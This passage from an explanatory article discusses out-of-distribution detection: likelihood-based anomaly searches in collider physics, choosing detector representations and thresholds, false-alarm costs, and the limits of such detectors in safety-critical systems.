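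There are also reasons to trust likelihood here. Physicists chose the quantities so that heavy unknown particles should produce extreme values, where the density is low. They checked the search on simulated examples of several hypothetical particles. The data are more like the tables on which likelihood rarely fails than like images. *Likelihood-Based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in CMS Dijet Events* (2026) also uses a flow's log-density to score collisions from CMS, another large experiment at the collider.

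But the problems seen on images persist. Duarte and colleagues warn that the directions in which the data vary least can dominate the likelihood. Amram and colleagues describe an asymmetry much like the one between CIFAR-10 and SVHN. An autoencoder, a network that compresses and restores its input, flags sprays of particles from top quarks if it has learned only ordinary sprays, but struggles to flag ordinary sprays, which are simpler, if it has learned top-quark ones. None of these searches has found new physics, so nobody knows how often they would catch a real signal.

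Detection during data-taking faces a stricter limit. In the period that ATLAS analysed, a first filter passed about 100,000 collisions per second, and the experiment could store about 1,250 of them. An out-of-distribution detector running on that filter's output with a 1% false-alarm rate would fill about 1,000 of those 1,250 slots with false alarms.

### Choosing and running a detector

The easiest representation to try is that of the model already doing the task. A larger pre-trained model is worth the extra computation mainly for near outliers, and specialised data such as tissue images need an encoder trained on similar data. With text generators, the detector can use the representation of either the input or the output. For the summarizer, Ren and colleagues found that the output worked better with their distance score, while AP-OOD missed 4.7% of outliers on the input and 16.3% on the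 output, so the better choice evidently depends on the score. Using the input lets the system stop before it generates anything.

Setting the threshold requires only familiar data, but a lot of it. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below one in ten thousand, a developer needs about 30,000 familiar inputs with no false alarms, three times the size of the CIFAR-10 test set. The developer also needs outliers to measure how many the detector misses. The most useful are near outliers that the system could plausibly encounter, since almost any detector does well on far ones.

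If some kinds of outlier are predictable, training on a few examples of each can improve detection, as the results of few-shot outlier exposure showed. At least one kind should stay out of training and serve only as a test. Hofmann and colleagues caution that the outliers used in training shape the boundary and may not match those that turn up later. They add that some outliers are hard to collect, such as the sounds of faulty machines, because machines seldom break down.

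The response to an alarm should depend on how much effort it takes. If one in ten thousand inputs is an outlier and the false-alarm rate is 1%, a person must review about 106 flagged inputs to find one outlier. Human review is worthwhile only if missing an outlier would do enough harm to justify 106 reviews. Otherwise, the system needs a response that takes less effort, such as asking the user to rephrase, switching to a more cautious program, or storing the input for later study.

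Likelihood is still a reasonable score when the inputs are a modest number of meaningful quantities and the expected outliers have extreme values. It works better as a ratio to a second model's likelihood, provided that the second model represents the outliers reasonably well. For raw images and text, a developer can run a quick check by scoring blank pictures or repeated phrases. If these receive the highest likelihoods, likelihood is unsafe to use alone.

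### Use in safety-critical systems

The best argument for relying on these detectors is that the alternative is often to have no detector. A medical classifier without one will give a diagnosis for any image, including one of the wrong organ. A detector built on a frozen transformer needs no class labels, takes little compute to run, and catches many kinds of plainly foreign input almost perfectly. If flagged cases go to a doctor, each outlier caught is one that would otherwise have received an automatic diagnosis.

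The argument against relying on these detectors is that their measured detection rates apply only to the outliers tested. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that most plausible outliers remain untested, and that it is unclear how well results on particular data sets predict detection in general. Misses can also be concentrated in one kind of object. In the NINCO tests, a detector that did well overall missed 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, so a system that repeatedly met one unforeseen object could fail nearly every time. The work on language models shows that a model can also be wrong about familiar inputs, and even a perfect outlier detector would leave those errors in place.

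The detectors are therefore useful as an additional check when an alarm leads to a safe and practical action, but they are not good enough to justify trusting every input they accept. If a detector catches 95% of some kind of outlier and has a false-alarm rate of 1%, the absence of an alarm reduces the odds that an input is such an outlier by a factor of about 20. The detector in the NINCO tests accepted 95% of familiar images and 98% of the fur seals, so the absence of an alarm slightly raises the odds that an image shows a fur seal.
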